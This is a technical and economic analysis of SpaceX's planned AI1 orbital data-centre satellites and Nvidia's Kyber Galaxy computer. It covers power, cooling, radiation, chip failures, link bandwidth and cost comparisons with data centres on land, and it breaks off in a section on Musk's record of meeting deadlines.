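
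AI1 would be 70 metres across when unfolded, about as wide as a Boeing 747, and 20 metres high. SpaceX says the satellite's computers will draw 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. Kenney (2026), in *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*, lists the satellite's other main parts: a 150-kilowatt solar array, 110 square metres of radiators carrying liquid coolant, spare pumping loops, and shielding against micrometeoroids (tiny, fast-moving grains of rock). Musk compared the computers to one Nvidia GB300 rack, which needs about 140 kilowatts on Earth.

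SpaceX puts the satellite's power-to-weight ratio at 70 kilowatts per ton, well below the 100 that Musk assumed in February. The satellite would weigh about 2.1 tons if that ratio refers to peak power and 1.7 tons if it refers to average power. A Starship carrying 100 tons could then launch 47 to 58 satellites, with 5.6 to 7 megawatts of computing on average. Existing approvals and clearances cover 145 flights a year, which would lift 0.8 to 1 gigawatt of computing, compared with 1.45 gigawatts at Musk's ratio.

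On 1 December, Nvidia (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer it is designing with SpaceX for these satellites. It has the same processors as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack for data centres on land: 72 Rubin graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the AI work, and 36 general-purpose Vera processors. Nvidia is aiming for a third of the rack's weight and volume, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Its engineers saved space by replacing internal cables with a midplane, a board that connects 18 blades of processors to nine blades of switches.

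Nvidia projects up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, in a low-precision number format. That is 72 times the 50 petaflops that SiliconANGLE (2026) gives for a single Rubin GPU, so Nvidia is assuming that every chip runs at full speed. The rest of the satellite will determine whether the chips can sustain that speed. Nvidia says its partners will provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch.

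Musk wants the first satellites in orbit in the fourth quarter of 2027. SpaceX is building a factory called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas, which it says could start producing thousands of AI satellites as soon as late 2027. If both dates hold, the first satellites will have spent a few weeks in orbit at most when mass production begins. SpaceX can improve the design from batch to batch, as it did with Starlink, but a fault that takes two years to appear could by then be in thousands of satellites.

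### Powering the chips

To find how much solar panel AI1 needs, divide its power by the sunlight falling on each square metre and by the share of that light the cells turn into electricity. With sunlight of 1,361 watts per square metre and cells of 25% efficiency, the sum is:

150,000 ÷ (1,361 × 0.25) ≈ 440 square metres

SpaceX expects less power from its panels. Kenney gives their output as 250 watts per square metre, about 18% of the sunlight, which raises the area needed to 600 square metres, or more than two tennis courts. The lower figure is sensible because cells lose efficiency when hot, the gaps between them produce nothing, and radiation gradually wears them out.

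Engineers have built larger arrays. The original panels on the International Space Station cover about 2,500 square metres and gave the station between 84 and 120 kilowatts. But SpaceX has to put about that much power on each of thousands of satellites.

The array has little power to spare. When the computers draw their full 150 kilowatts, they use all the power the panels produce, so the pumps, lasers and thrusters have to run on batteries. At their average draw of 120 kilowatts, the computers leave 30 kilowatts for the other systems.

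Time in the Earth's shadow uses up that margin. SpaceX advertises continuous sunlight for AI1, but at 550 kilometres the satellite could spend up to about 20 minutes at a time in shadow. Running 120 kilowatts of chips for that long would take about 40 kilowatt-hours of batteries. The batteries would weigh around 200 kilograms if they could drain completely each time, and perhaps twice that if they had to last through thousands of passages. SpaceX could instead run the chips more slowly in shadow.

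Half of Starmind's satellites would circle closer to the equator and spend more time in Earth's shadow, which could cut the same array's average output to about 100 kilowatts. SpaceX would have to give those satellites larger panels or less computing.

### Getting rid of the heat

AI1's coolant would carry heat from the chips to the radiators. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount they can shed as infrared light:

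P = εσAT⁴

P is the heat the radiator sheds, in watts. ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and is about 0.9 for a good coating. σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the radiating area in square metres. T is the surface temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, so 0 °C is 273 K.

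Temperature matters so much because the formula raises it to the fourth power. Doubling a radiator's area doubles the heat it can shed, but so does raising its temperature by only 19%. A hot radiator can therefore be small and light, but the chips must be even hotter, since heat flows only from hot to cold.

AI1's 110 square metres could be the area of one face of the radiator panels. Both faces radiate, so A would be 220 square metres, and the radiator would have to reach about 340 K (67 °C) to shed 150 kilowatts. If 110 square metres is the total for both faces, it would have to reach about 404 K (131 °C).

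The radiator also absorbs heat from its surroundings. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square metre. A radiator edge-on to the planet at 600 kilometres would absorb about 12 kilowatts of this across 220 square metres of surface. Direct sunlight on one face would add about 30 kilowatts, even with a white coating that absorbs only a fifth of the light.

| Heat to shed | Both faces of 110 m² radiate | 110 m² is the total of both faces |
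|---|---|---|
| 120 kW from the chips | 48 °C | 109 °C |
| 150 kW from the chips | 67 °C | 131 °C |
| 150 kW, plus heat from the Earth | 73 °C | 135 °C |
| 150 kW, plus heat from the Earth and full sunlight on one face | 88 °C | 145 °C |

AI chips generally slow down or shut off at around 90 to 100 °C, so the temperatures in the right-hand column are too high for them. SpaceX almost certainly means 110 square metres of radiator panel that sheds heat from both faces. It can keep most direct sunlight off the radiators by turning them edge-on to the Sun. They should also face away from the hot solar panels, because a radiator sheds less heat when it faces a warm surface, according to NASA guidance cited by GeekRadar.

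Even then, AI1 would run warmer than a data centre on land. Nvidia designed the ground version of the Vera Rubin rack to take in coolant at 45 °C. With the Earth's heat included, AI1's radiators would average about 56 °C at 120 kilowatts and 73 °C at 150. To hold them at 45 °C at full power, SpaceX would need about 160 square metres of radiator, almost half as much again as AI1 has. Alternatively, it could let the chips run hotter or use the full 150 kilowatts only in short bursts.

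For a satellite with 150 kilowatts of solar panels, a bigger radiator is a better choice than a heat pump. A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could keep the chips cool while making the radiator hotter and therefore smaller. But moving 150 kilowatts of heat from 50 °C to 131 °C would take 38 kilowatts of power even with a perfect heat pump, and the radiator would have to shed that energy too.

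The radiators' weight is a harder problem than their temperature. The six main radiators on the International Space Station shed about 70 kilowatts of heat and weigh more than six tons, or about 14 kilograms per square metre. At that weight per square metre, AI1's radiators would weigh about 1.5 tons. If a land-based rack weighs 1.4 tons and Nvidia meets its target, Kyber Galaxy will weigh a little under half a ton. Together, the radiators and Kyber Galaxy would make up nearly all the weight of a 2.1-ton satellite and exceed that of a 1.7-ton one, before counting batteries, lasers, fuel or 600 square metres of solar panels.

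SpaceX therefore needs radiators several times lighter than the station's. That seems possible, because NASA built the station's radiators to last for decades near astronauts, and SpaceX can accept more risk with cheap satellites. But micrometeoroids can puncture thinner panels more easily, and the coolant would leak out. AI1's spare pumping loops should keep some cooling running after a leak, if valves can isolate the damaged part.

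In March Musk called the question of cooling in orbit a "bizarre debate" and said that a company with 10,000 satellites in orbit knows how to get rid of heat, as Griessel (2026) reports in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*. That experience is relevant, but a recent Starlink's panels produce about 28 kilowatts, so AI1 would have to shed more than five times as much heat. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more cautious the same month, saying "We have to figure out how to cool these systems out in space," according to ISS Tracker's *Nvidia unveils AI computing module for space-based data centers*.

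SpaceX says its radiators will cut the electricity used for cooling to about a tenth of what a data centre on land needs. This is plausible, because AI1 has pumps but no chillers or fans. However, saving this electricity means launching extra weight.

### Errors and damage from radiation

Over years in orbit, radiation leaves electric charge trapped in a chip's insulating layers, until transistors leak current or stop switching properly. A single fast particle can also flip a bit in memory, corrupt a calculation or crash a processor. In the worst case it causes a latch-up, a short circuit that can destroy the chip unless the satellite quickly cuts the power.

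Google's proton test suggests that modern AI chips can survive gradual radiation damage, but Google estimated the dose for an orbit at 650 kilometres. The dose rises steeply towards 1,000 kilometres, near the top of the range in SpaceX's licence, because satellites there are closer to the belts of charged particles held by the Earth's magnetic field. Polar orbits, which offer the most sunlight, also pass through regions where that field gives less protection from solar storms. A storm could disrupt much of a constellation at once, whereas ordinary radiation errors affect one satellite at a time.

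If Rubin chips had silent errors as often as Google's did, a satellite with 72 of them would produce one or two wrong calculations a day. Most users would never notice them. Crashes are more disruptive because a large model runs on many chips together, and one crash can stop them all. Two ten-minute restarts a day would take up about 1.4% of a satellite's working time.

Nvidia has given Kyber Galaxy extra radiation tolerance and "single-event upset recovery", the ability to recover after a particle disrupts the system, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026). GeekRadar says customers will care more about how often the computer has to stop.

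Spacecraft designers often use lockstep processing, in which two processors do the same calculation and compare the results. SiliconANGLE suggested that a smaller space computer Nvidia announced in March might work this way. Lockstep catches errors reliably but halves the useful computing, a serious drawback for a satellite meant to supply as much computing as possible. Memory that corrects its own errors, along with quick arithmetic checks on the results, takes far less computing and catches many of the same mistakes.

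### Chips that nobody can repair

Chips also fail on land, where a technician can replace them. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model about 200 times in 54 days. The training used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, so the rate was roughly eight faults a year for every 100 chips. Some of those chips probably worked again after a reset, so the rate of permanent failure was lower.

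The table shows how many of a satellite's 72 GPUs would still work if they failed at random and nobody replaced them.

| Chips lost each year | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71 | 68 | 65 |
| 5% | 68 | 62 | 56 |
| 8% | 66 | 56 | 47 |

SpaceX could tolerate losing 2% of its computing a year. At 8%, a third would be gone by the end of a five-year mission, although the panels and radiators could still support the full amount. One fault could also disable several chips, because chips share parts. Each of Kyber Galaxy's 18 processor blades holds four GPUs, so a fault in one blade's power supply would disable all four. If all the coolant leaked out, the satellite would lose all 72 GPUs.

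Musk's plan to run chips on the ground first and launch only the ones that survive should remove many of the early failures. There is also evidence that computers can run reliably when nobody touches them. Microsoft sealed more than 800 servers in a steel cylinder and left it on the seabed off Scotland for two years. In 2020 it reported that they had failed at an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. But those servers sat in cool, dry nitrogen and didn't have to survive a rocket launch or the radiation in space.

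Heat also ages chips. A common but rough rule of thumb is that electronics last half as long for every 10 °C they run hotter. SpaceX could use a smaller radiator by running it hotter, but the chips would then wear out sooner.

Temperature changes also do damage, because different materials expand by different amounts, which slowly cracks the joints between them. A satellite in constant sunlight largely avoids this, but one that passes through shadow on every orbit would heat and cool about 26,000 times in five years, unless its batteries kept the chips running and warm.

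A satellite's chips may become obsolete before they wear out. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes) per megawatt as its GB200 rack, which began shipping less than two years earlier. On land, a company can install new racks in an old building and keep using its power and cooling, but in orbit it has to launch a new satellite. Until it does, the old chips take up solar panels and radiators that newer chips could use to do much more computing. How much a shorter useful life adds to the price of computing depends mainly on the cost of the chips.

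### What Starcloud's satellite has shown

According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Starcloud-1's main purpose was to test whether its H100 chip could work reliably in a vacuum, under radiation and through repeated heating and cooling. The satellite weighed only 130 pounds (59 kilograms).

In December 2025, a month after the launch, Starcloud's executives said the test had succeeded, GeekWire reported. The satellite ran Gemma, one of Google's open models, and trained a very small language model, NanoGPT, on the works of Shakespeare. According to Starcloud, this made it the first spacecraft to train a language model. The results were in poor English; one answer read, "They can it like you from me speak."

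The training showed that an ordinary data-centre chip could survive a launch and then do long calculations in orbit. But it provides little evidence about how often such chips fail, because even if 8% of H100s failed every year, a single one would have a 92% chance of getting through its first year.

Starcloud's cooling method would also be hard to scale up. In an interview for AI Outcomes, *Ep36 First GPU trains & inferences in space!* (2025), the company's chief executive, Philip Johnston, says Starcloud submerged the H100's circuit board in wax. Wax absorbs a lot of heat as it melts and can release it slowly after the chip stops. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so about two kilograms of wax could absorb its heat for ten minutes. At 120 kilowatts, AI1 would need about 360 kilograms for the same ten minutes, and the heat would still have to leave through a radiator afterwards.

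In September 2026 Starcloud was preparing a second satellite for launch before the end of the year and planned to use it partly to mine Bitcoin, as Tyson (2026) reported in *‘We’ll be the first to mine Bitcoin in space’ says Nvidia-backed startup*. Mining suits a satellite well because it sends almost no data, it can stop and restart at any time, and a wrong calculation does little harm.

No one has yet tested AI chips in orbit under the conditions planned for AI1. Starcloud-1 carried a single H100, and Google's prototype runs one chip at a time in short bursts. AI1 would run 72 newer chips continuously on more than a hundred times as much power. SpaceX can test most of the cooling system in a vacuum chamber, but it will need months in orbit to learn how the chips, pumps and radiators age together.

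### Which AI work a satellite can do

Inference suits AI1 because a whole model fits on one satellite. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Kyber Galaxy's 72 GPUs should have about 20 terabytes of fast memory in total. Users' questions could reach the satellite through Starlink.

Text also needs very little bandwidth. A token is about four bytes, so even a satellite that produced a million tokens a second would send only 32 megabits a second. Enough of these satellites to use a gigawatt of power would together send about 270 gigabits a second. Images and video would need much more bandwidth, but ordinary laser links could still handle many of those jobs.

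A satellite that carries a single rack may produce fewer tokens from its 120 kilowatts than the same chips would on the ground. Operators on land can improve inference by connecting different kinds of machine, which a lone satellite can't do. Nvidia, for example, recommends combining Vera Rubin racks with racks of its Groq chips for the largest models and longest documents.

Training a large model is much harder to split up. Thousands of chips each work on part of the data, then combine their results before the next step. The speeds below show the gap between the links inside a data centre and those that satellites have or will have. The figure for a single GPU counts both directions.

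| Connection | Gigabits per second | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU to others in its rack | 28,800 | In use on land |
| One Vera Rubin rack to other racks | About 115,000 | In use on land |
| Google's link between neighbouring satellites | About 10,000 | Planned |
| Blue Origin's TeraWave network | Up to 6,000 | Planned |
| All links of one Starlink V3 satellite | About 4,000 | First launched in 2026 |
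| Satellite lasers now on sale | 1–100 | In use in orbit |

SpaceX promises "high-speed laser links" between its AI satellites but doesn't say how fast they will be. Suppose each satellite trains its own copy of a trillion-parameter model and shares its results after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each satellite would have to send about four terabytes per step if the results were combined in the usual way. That takes more than five minutes at 100 gigabits a second, three seconds at the speed Google wants, and about a third of a second between racks on land. At 100 gigabits a second, the exchanges in a run of 100,000 steps would take a year.

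Researchers have developed training methods in which groups of chips share results only once every few hundred steps, which would make slow links much less of a problem. But they have mostly used these methods to link a few large groups, and training tends to become less efficient as the number of groups grows. A constellation of separate AI1s would have thousands of groups, each with only 72 chips.

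Some of the work in training is inference, however. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and developers use the successful attempts to improve it. Satellites could generate the attempts and send them down as text, while a data centre on land updated the model. The satellites would then need the new version, but a one-terabyte model takes only 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second, and each satellite could pass it on to the next.

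## What computing costs in orbit and on land

For Musk's February forecast to come true, a satellite must keep its chips powered, cool and working for less money than a data center on land. He had made the same forecast in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that orbit would be the lowest-cost place for AI "within two years, maybe three at the latest". The chips cost about the same in either place, so any savings would have to come from other expenses.

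### A gigawatt on land

In May 2026, Forethought published the most detailed open cost comparison. It estimates that a one-gigawatt, grid-connected data centre costs $37.6 billion over five years, including $25.6 billion for chips and other computing hardware. The remaining $12 billion covers power, cooling, the building and staff. Because the building and its equipment last much longer than the chips, Forethought spreads their price over 20 years and includes only a quarter of it in the five-year total.

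*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) breaks down the cost of computing on land further. The table combines those figures with the electricity bill at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Part of a one-gigawatt data centre | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $25.6 billion (Forethought) or $12–20 billion (van Berkel) |
| Electrical equipment | $14–18 billion |
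| Cooling | $5–10 billion |
| Land and construction | $7–12 billion |
| Electricity, per year | $0.53 billion |
| Staff, maintenance and taxes, per year | $0.25–0.4 billion |

A data centre drawing one gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $526 million. Over five years that comes to $2.6 billion, about a tenth of the price of the chips.

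Van Berkel's chip price looks too low for current hardware, but the other figures agree with Forethought's. A quarter of the cost of the electrical equipment, cooling, land and construction is $6.5 to $10 billion, and five years of running costs add about $4.5 billion. New Space Economy cites an estimate from the property firm JLL that the basic structure of a data centre will cost $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, or $11.3 billion per gigawatt, excluding land.

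Free sunlight replaces the electricity and the electrical equipment, which together cost roughly $6 to $7 billion every five years, less than a fifth of the total. A satellite also needs no building or chillers, but even if SpaceX could make and launch its satellites at no cost, it would save only the $12 billion, or about a third of the total.

### How launch price and weight combine

The cost of launching a gigawatt of computing capacity is its weight multiplied by the launch price per kilogram. Musk assumes 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, so a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tons. Other estimates of the weight are higher.

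| Weight per kilowatt | Where the figure comes from | Launch at $1,500/kg | At $200/kg | At $100/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | Musk in February | $15 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 14 kg | SpaceX's figure for AI1 | $21 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 20 kg | A recent Starlink | $30 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 40 kg | Turyshev's benchmark | $60 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |

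The 40-kilogram benchmark comes from *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), in which Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated how much solar panel and radiator a megawatt of computing needs. The solar panels came to 17 kilograms per kilowatt and the radiators to 12.5. The rest of the spacecraft added 5 to 30, for a total of 34 to 59.

Forethought's model implies similar weights. Its conservative design needs almost 6 kilograms of radiator per kilowatt. Forethought puts this at about 13% of the system's mass, so the whole system must weigh about 44 kilograms per kilowatt. The same calculation gives about 35 for the middle case. Both are more than twice as heavy per kilowatt as AI1.

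Forethought calculates that the solar array on a Starlink V3 produces 91 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, AI1's 150-kilowatt array would weigh about 1.65 tons, out of a total of at most 2.1 tons. The computer would take up most of the rest, leaving almost nothing for the radiators. Forethought thinks a stripped-down array of ordinary silicon cells could reach 189 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight of AI1's array to 0.8 tons. SpaceX therefore needs something close to that design to meet its own figure.

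Launch prices are still far above $200 a kilogram. According to Contrary Research's summary of SpaceX's prospectus, the price is about $2,700 a kilogram for the first version of Falcon 9 and $1,400 for Falcon Heavy. SpaceX hopes that Starship will cut NASA's historical average of $18,500 by at least 99%, to $185 or less. The consultancy Bain estimates that launching a gigawatt at current satellite weights would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* gives a list price of roughly $74 million a flight, so those flights would cost around $74 billion, about twice Forethought's five-year total for a data centre on land.

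Economists led by Alessio Terzi at Cambridge expect launch prices to fall more slowly than Musk does. They used data on 4,400 rockets to project a drop from $3,868 a kilogram in 2025 to $273 in 2040, according to Space Daily's *In July 2026, Cambridge economist Alessio Terzi and colleagues* (2026). Those are prices for customers, and SpaceX's own cost could be much lower. SpaceX's rivals are not promising cheap launches and want a new way of pricing as SpaceX winds down Falcon 9, Russell (2026) reports in *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say*.

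Forethought estimates SpaceX's launch cost by assuming that a Starship costs $90 million to build. If SpaceX threw away both the booster and the ship after every flight, launch would cost about $475 a kilogram. Flying each booster ten times would reduce that to $228. Flying both the booster and the ship ten times would reduce it to $93, and flying both 25 times would reduce it to $51. Getting to $100 therefore depends on reusing the ship, which SpaceX has not yet done.

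### The rest of the satellite

Turyshev combines launch and construction in one condition. Leaving out the chips, which both sides need, orbit can compete only if:

(L + B) × m + G + O ≤ C

L is the cost of launching a kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m is the satellite's weight per kilowatt. Per kilowatt, G is the cost of links to the ground, O is the cost of operations, and C is the cost of the facility on land.

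Turyshev takes C to be between $10,000 and $40,000. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, and with G and O set to zero, a company could spend at most $250 to $1,000 on building and launching each kilogram. If AI1 weighs 14 kilograms per kilowatt, that limit rises to between $700 and $2,800, and a launch price of $200 per kilogram would leave SpaceX $500 to $2,600 for construction. The condition is only a first test, because it leaves out the electricity a data centre buys and doesn't account for its building outlasting several generations of satellites.

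Power is one cost that could easily be lower in orbit. Forethought estimates that enough Starlink-type solar panels to supply a steady kilowatt cost about $1,200 and weigh 17.6 kilograms. An off-grid plant on land that combines solar, batteries and a gas turbine costs about $5,600 per kilowatt. The $4,400 difference would cover launching the panels at $250 a kilogram, so orbital solar is cheaper if launch costs less than that. A land plant with only solar panels and batteries costs about $20,300 per kilowatt, which makes orbital solar cheaper even at a launch price of $1,000 a kilogram.

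This supports Musk's argument that power is cheaper in space, but the saving is small. At $200 a kilogram, a gigawatt of solar power in orbit would cost $4.7 billion, including launch, compared with $5.6 billion for the solar and gas plant. SpaceX would save $0.9 billion on a project that costs more than $35 billion.

The cost of ground links depends on how much data a job moves. In one of Turyshev's examples, satellites exchange 15 gigabytes with the ground for every kilowatt-hour they use. If a relay service charged a cent per gigabyte, that would be equivalent to adding about $10 billion to the construction cost of each gigawatt. At a million tokens a second, an AI1 would send only about 0.12 gigabytes of text per kilowatt-hour, and the same service would add less than $100 million per gigawatt. For jobs that move large files to and from the ground, relay charges could cancel out the whole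 cost advantage of computing in orbit.

When a chip fails, the panels and radiators that support it go unused. Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing fails each year, so 38% has failed after five years, and it adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. Without failures, its cost estimate for orbit at a launch price of $100 a kilogram would fall by about $2.6 billion.

Robots could replace broken and outdated parts, but they would need deliveries of new ones. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates that a serviced cluster would weigh 50 to 75 kilograms per kilowatt and need about 6.6 tons of new parts per megawatt each year. For a gigawatt, that is 6,600 tons, which would cost $1.3 billion a year to launch at $200 a kilogram. Electricity for the same data centre on land would cost $526 million a year. Launching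 the parts would therefore cost more than orbit saves on electricity unless the launch price fell below about $80 a kilogram.

SpaceX plans to replace whole satellites instead. A gigawatt of AI1s weighs 14,300 tons, so replacing a fifth of them each year would mean launching about 2,900 tons for $570 million. That is close to the electricity bill on land. Google used the same comparison for its $200 threshold.

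### What the independent models find

Canales reviewed four independent cost models in December 2026 and found that orbital computing cost roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as computing on land in those models. The models below give a similar range, except for Forethought's, in which orbit becomes cheaper if launch prices fall far enough.

The consultancy BCG compared costs over 20 years. Turyshev's final paper in the same series compares the cost of completed calculations, according to Tomaswick's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (2026). Brendan Burke, an analyst at the Futurum Group, gave prices per watt in a podcast, which the firm summarised in *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026).

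| Model | Main assumptions | Cost of orbit relative to land | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 20 years; failed satellites often need replacing whole | 2.5–3 times today, about 1.5 in ten years, 1.1 at best | Fewer than 5% of satellites failing, as well as cheap launches and light satellites |
| Forethought | 5 years; same chip cost in both places; 9% of computing lost a year | 1.3 times at $250/kg, 0.9 at $100, 0.8 at $50 | Launch staying above roughly $130/kg, or satellites heavier than it assumes |
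| Turyshev | $100/kg; new computers every four years | 1.2–1.3 times | Electricity on land at about 25 cents a kilowatt-hour |
| Futurum | Leaves out the chips | About 4.5 times | Much cheaper launches |

BCG and Forethought disagree about chip costs as well as launch costs. BCG estimates that a gigawatt of computing in orbit would cost $660 to $750 billion over 20 years, compared with $230 to $300 billion on land. Launch accounts for about a fifth of the orbital total, so even if it were free, orbit would still cost about twice as much. Chips make up half of the orbital total, or at least $330 billion, which is more than the entire cost of the data centre on land, including chips. BCG must therefore expect satellites to use many more chips than a data centre on land, or to need more expensive ones, whereas Forethought assumes the same spending on chips in both places.

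The cost of computing in orbit depends partly on how many satellites fail. If launch prices fall by two-thirds and satellites weigh half as much, BCG estimates that computing in orbit would cost 1.8 times as much as on land with a 30% failure rate, and 1.5 times as much with a 10% rate. Contrary Research says that about 10% of Starlink satellites fail, so BCG's lower rate is already realistic for simpler satellites, but nobody knows the rate for satellites full of AI chips.

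Forethought's result depends more on weight. At a launch price of $250 a kilogram, Forethought estimates a five-year cost of $48.2 billion in orbit, almost $11 billion more than on land. This assumes that the satellites weigh about 44 kilograms per kilowatt. If they weighed only 14 kilograms per kilowatt, as SpaceX says AI1 will, launch costs would fall by about $7.4 billion, or by $10 billion with the 38% allowance for failures. Orbit would then cost about $38 billion, nearly the same as land. SpaceX could therefore match the cost on land without Forethought's launch price of $100 a kilogram, provided it can build AI1 as light as promised without spending much more on it.

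In Forethought's most favourable case, with launch at $50 and much lighter hardware, orbit costs $30.3 billion. That is 19% less than a grid-connected data centre, which is a large saving in a competitive business but not enough to make orbit "by far the cheapest". Forethought expected orbit to become competitive three to five years after May 2026 if Starship's development stayed on schedule. The earliest date in that range is a few months after Musk's deadline of February 2029.

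Turyshev is less hopeful at the same launch price of $100, partly because of replacement costs. Replacing only the computers and keeping the solar panels would cut the cargo by 43% but the cost of each calculation by only 10%, because new processors and memory are so expensive. If only the AI chips were replaced, the old memory and network would slow them down, and each calculation would cost 15% more than if the whole computer were new.

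Turyshev's result would reverse if electricity cost 25 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is more than three times what large customers pay in Texas, and more than the 21 cents they pay in California. Forethought estimates that an off-grid plant with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine can supply power for 12.8 cents, so scarcity would have to push the price of electricity to about twice that level.

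Burke estimates that computing costs $75 a watt in orbit and $17 on land, before chips. He argues that rising costs on land help the case for orbit, because Nvidia's guidance for its next systems implies about $100 billion per gigawatt. But most of that increase is presumably in the price of computing hardware, which satellites need too, so it wouldn't make orbit more competitive. The ratio of orbital cost to land cost would fall from about 2.4 with Forethought's chip price to 1.6 at $100 billion, though orbit would still cost $58 billion more per gigawatt.

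The highest estimate comes from Amanda Peterson Corio, head of data-centre energy at Google, which is building its own satellites. She said orbit could cost up to 100 times as much as land, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. A large constellation could not cost that much at the prices discussed here. Even at $2,700 a kilogram and 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launching a gigawatt would cost $108 billion, about three times the cost of the land centre. The figure could be right for power alone, or for a small experimental satellite.

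Comparing prices per gigawatt is also imperfect, because chips in orbit may do less work with the same power. SemiAnalysis' *Space Datacenter TCO Model*, which covers 2026 to 2050, calculates the cost per billion tokens as well, which is closer to what customers buy.

### Starcloud's much lower estimate

In a 2024 white paper, Starcloud made the best-known case for cheap computing in orbit. It compared the cost of running a 40-megawatt cluster for ten years on land and in orbit, excluding the chips. On land, electricity at 4 cents a kilowatt-hour, cooling and backup power came to $167 million. In orbit, the company expected to pay $8.2 million, made up of $5 million for a single launch, $2 million for solar panels and $1.2 million for shielding.

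Starcloud assumed a launch price of $30 a kilogram. Forethought estimates that SpaceX would have to fly each booster and each ship about 50 times to lower its own cost to $32, and Starcloud would presumably have to pay SpaceX a profit as well. Canales notes that Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, cited $500 a kilogram in March 2026. Forethought calls Starcloud's published estimates overly optimistic but allows that the company may have engineering ideas it has not revealed.

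In Starcloud's comparison, orbit would still be cheaper than land if launch cost $500 a kilogram instead of $30. Starcloud's $5 million for launch pays for about 170 tons at $30 a kilogram. At $500, launching that weight would cost $83 million and the shielding $20 million. But 170 tons for 40 megawatts is only about 4 kilograms per kilowatt, less than a third of AI1's weight per kilowatt. At 14 kilograms per kilowatt and $500 a kilogram, launch would cost $286 million, far more than the total cost on land, and Starcloud would have to pay it twice if the satellites lasted five years.

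Starcloud's figure of $2 million for 40 megawatts of solar panels also looks too low. At Forethought's price for Starlink-type panels, they would cost $48 million. Starcloud has raised money on the promise of orbital computing. *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (Jewett, 2026) reports that it raised another $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $2.3 billion. Its overall estimate is useful mainly for showing how light and cheap a satellite would have to be for computing in orbit to cost much less than on land.

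### What earlier delivery is worth

Orbit could attract buyers without being cheaper if it were available sooner. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) says a new AI data centre may wait five to 15 years for power in some places. SemiAnalysis's estimate of inference revenue implies a gross profit of roughly $250 million a day per gigawatt, so the profit lost during a long wait would far exceed the price of any rocket.

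By Forethought's estimates, an orbital data centre would cost about $10.6 billion more than one on the grid if the launch price were $250 a kilogram. A company would recover that in six weeks if its satellites were running while a rival waited for power. BCG estimates that computing in orbit today would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as on land. At that ratio, the extra $56 to $75 billion would take seven to ten months to recover. These times assume today's profits, which may not last. If a gigawatt earned a tenth as much, the $10.6 billion would take 14 months to recover and the $56 to $75 billion would take six to eight years, longer than the satellites would last.

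But a buyer would compare orbit with the fastest option on land, not the slowest grid connection. Developers can already avoid the wait for a grid connection by buying engines, fuel cells or batteries. Forethought estimates that an off-grid data centre running entirely on its own solar panels and batteries would cost $42.5 billion over five years. That is expensive for land but still $5.7 billion less than orbit with launch at $250 a kilogram. Buyers would therefore pay extra to save time only if orbit were available sooner than the fastest option on land, and only for the months saved.

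If nobody could add computing capacity on land at any price, buyers could get new capacity only in orbit. At current revenues, a gigawatt would bring in about $500 billion over five years, enough to pay for satellites that cost three times as much as capacity on land. SpaceX could then charge almost as much as customers could earn from the computing, and would keep most of the benefit. Companies with spare racks could not launch them, because satellites need lighter computers such as Kyber Galaxy. They would have to order these a year or more ahead, before they knew whether the shortage would last.

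Some customers might pay extra for computing in orbit for reasons other than speed. BCG expects orbital data centres to take 10 to 15% of the AI data-centre market by 2040, even though they will remain more expensive than those on land. Most of their work would be jobs that can wait, such as bulk translation, and processing government data that must not pass through another country or images that satellites have taken.

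## Musk's record with dates, his financial stake and the betting markets

Most of the dates in the orbital plan come from Musk or SpaceX, and how much to trust them depends partly on how accurate his earlier dates were.

### How often his dates have held

*NYT Analysis*, by Grind, Ewing and colleagues for the New York Times in June 2026, is the largest count of Musk's deadlines. According to NDTV, they reviewed more than 69,000 of his posts and public comments from the past 15 years and found 602 business goals with deadlines. Musk met 19% of the goals on time, and he met 35% late or not at all. Another 33% could not be verified, and 13% were not yet due. Of the goals with a known result, he met about 35% on time.

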